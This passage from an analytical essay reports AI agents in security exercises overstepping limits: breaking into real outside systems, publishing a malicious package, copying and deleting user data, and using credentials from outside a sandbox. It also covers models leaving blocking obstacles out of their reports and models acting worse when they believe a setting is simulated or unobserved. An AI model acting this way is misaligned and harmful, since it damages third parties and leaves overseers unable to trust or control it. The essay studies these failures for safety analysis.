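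| Model | What it did | How it described the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | simulated |
| Unreleased research model | broke into an unrelated organisation's system | simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | copied a real company's user data and deleted records | real, but part of the exercise |
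| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | entered an outsider's system and read someone's personal information | part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described such a result as real only about 1% of the time. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access. The copies were also answering a direct question, while Mythos 5 had to raise the matter unprompted.

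Other experiments are harder to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that nobody overseeing the test would read its answer (27% of the time, against 13%).

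### What an ideal agent would have done

An ideal agent would have worked out whether the internet was real within the 1,881 actions that Mythos 5 took. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that the internet is fake, and each new result is twice as likely if the internet is real. After ten independent results, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 99 in favour of a real internet, a probability of about 91%.

An ideal agent that wanted to find the flag without harming outsiders would have stopped. One that wanted only the flag would have carried on, but it would have had no reason to convince itself that the internet was fake, and it would have hidden its actions if discovery could have ended the attempt. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 did look for money and login details, but only to complete the exercise.

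The models fit neither description well. When the researchers inserted a clear statement that a system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7's behaviour seemed to depend more on permission than on whether the target was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns and 67% of reruns with extra evidence that the company was real. The rate fell to about 23% when there was a notice on the system that access wasn't allowed, and to zero when the user said it wasn't.

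When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns in between. A stable goal does not easily explain this difference, since the instruction meant the same thing in both cases. Mythos 5 apparently continued partly because it had already been doing so, much as the agents in the goal drift experiments carried on a predecessor's trades.

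The models also didn't behave like agents that value the flag above everything else. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally damaged its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a software fault prevented it. When the researchers gave the unreleased model a way to give up without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. These models did pursue their tasks recklessly when they had no clear way to stop, which is dangerous.

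### How newer models compare

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits, and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates probably overstate how often such behaviour would happen in normal use.

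The November 2026 Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes a test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

Since the more capable model broke the limits far less often, capability alone can't explain the behaviour. Training explains at least some of it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a comparison model trained with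 more of these exercises scored about 2.8, and the released version scored about 4.1.

OpenAI reported mixed results the same month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An ideal agent serving its user would report such obstacles, while one that wanted only to look successful might not. The omissions could also come from a habit of writing up work as if it were finished. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent made them much rarer, which is easier to explain by a habit than by a determination to hide failures.

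### When thousands of copies work together

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of a model working alone. Developers increasingly run many copies as a team, which makes it harder to say what counts as the agent. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the article, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did about a century of single-agent work.

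A team like this can be much closer to ideal than its members. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a crucial step, and a program can check whether a proposed step is valid. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but if 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The team can succeed even if its members are erratic and nearly always wrong, because the program rejects invalid steps.

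There is no such checker for running a shop, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s second agent didn't save its business. Extra copies also don't help with mistakes they all make, and if one copy has a blind spot, the others probably have it too. In Opus 4.7's incident, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target in four separate runs of the same test.

A team can be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent. A board that votes by majority can have circular preferences even when none of its members does, and the three models in the vending contest undermined agreements that would have made them all money. To predict behaviour, it makes sense to treat as the agent whichever unit, a single model or a whole team, acts in the way best explained by a single goal. In the Navier–Stokes case, that was the whole team, which worked for 88 hours towards a goal OpenAI had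 chosen. In the vending contest, it was each model separately.

### How much the cases can tell us

All these cases come from people who were looking for failures or who reported them because they were striking. Wang and colleagues trained a program to find KataGo's worst positions, and the newspaper's reporters were trying to fool the shopkeeper. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as serious as its four. That suggests such events are rare. But we can't calculate a useful probability from the total, because it includes many tasks in which a model had no reason or opportunity to break into anything.

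The security tests were also unusual because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, asked the models to attack something, and in some cases left them with a task they couldn't complete. However, the behaviour doesn't depend on a false statement about internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions there.

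A bigger difficulty is that models often suspect they are in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Suspicion might make a model behave better if it expects someone to penalise bad behaviour, or worse if it concludes that nobody real can suffer. In a slide from its talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference, Andon Labs quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

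This makes both the low sandbox figure for Mythos 5.2 and the deception in Vending-Bench harder to interpret. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and five days later Andon Labs published results in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Andon Labs' co-founder argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from the real world. The Mythos 5 incident supports him, since the model treated the real internet as a simulation for most of its run. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation can still do harm if it's wrong.

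In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, the next generation of models could be more dangerous simply because they can do more, even if they are no closer to being perfect rational agents.
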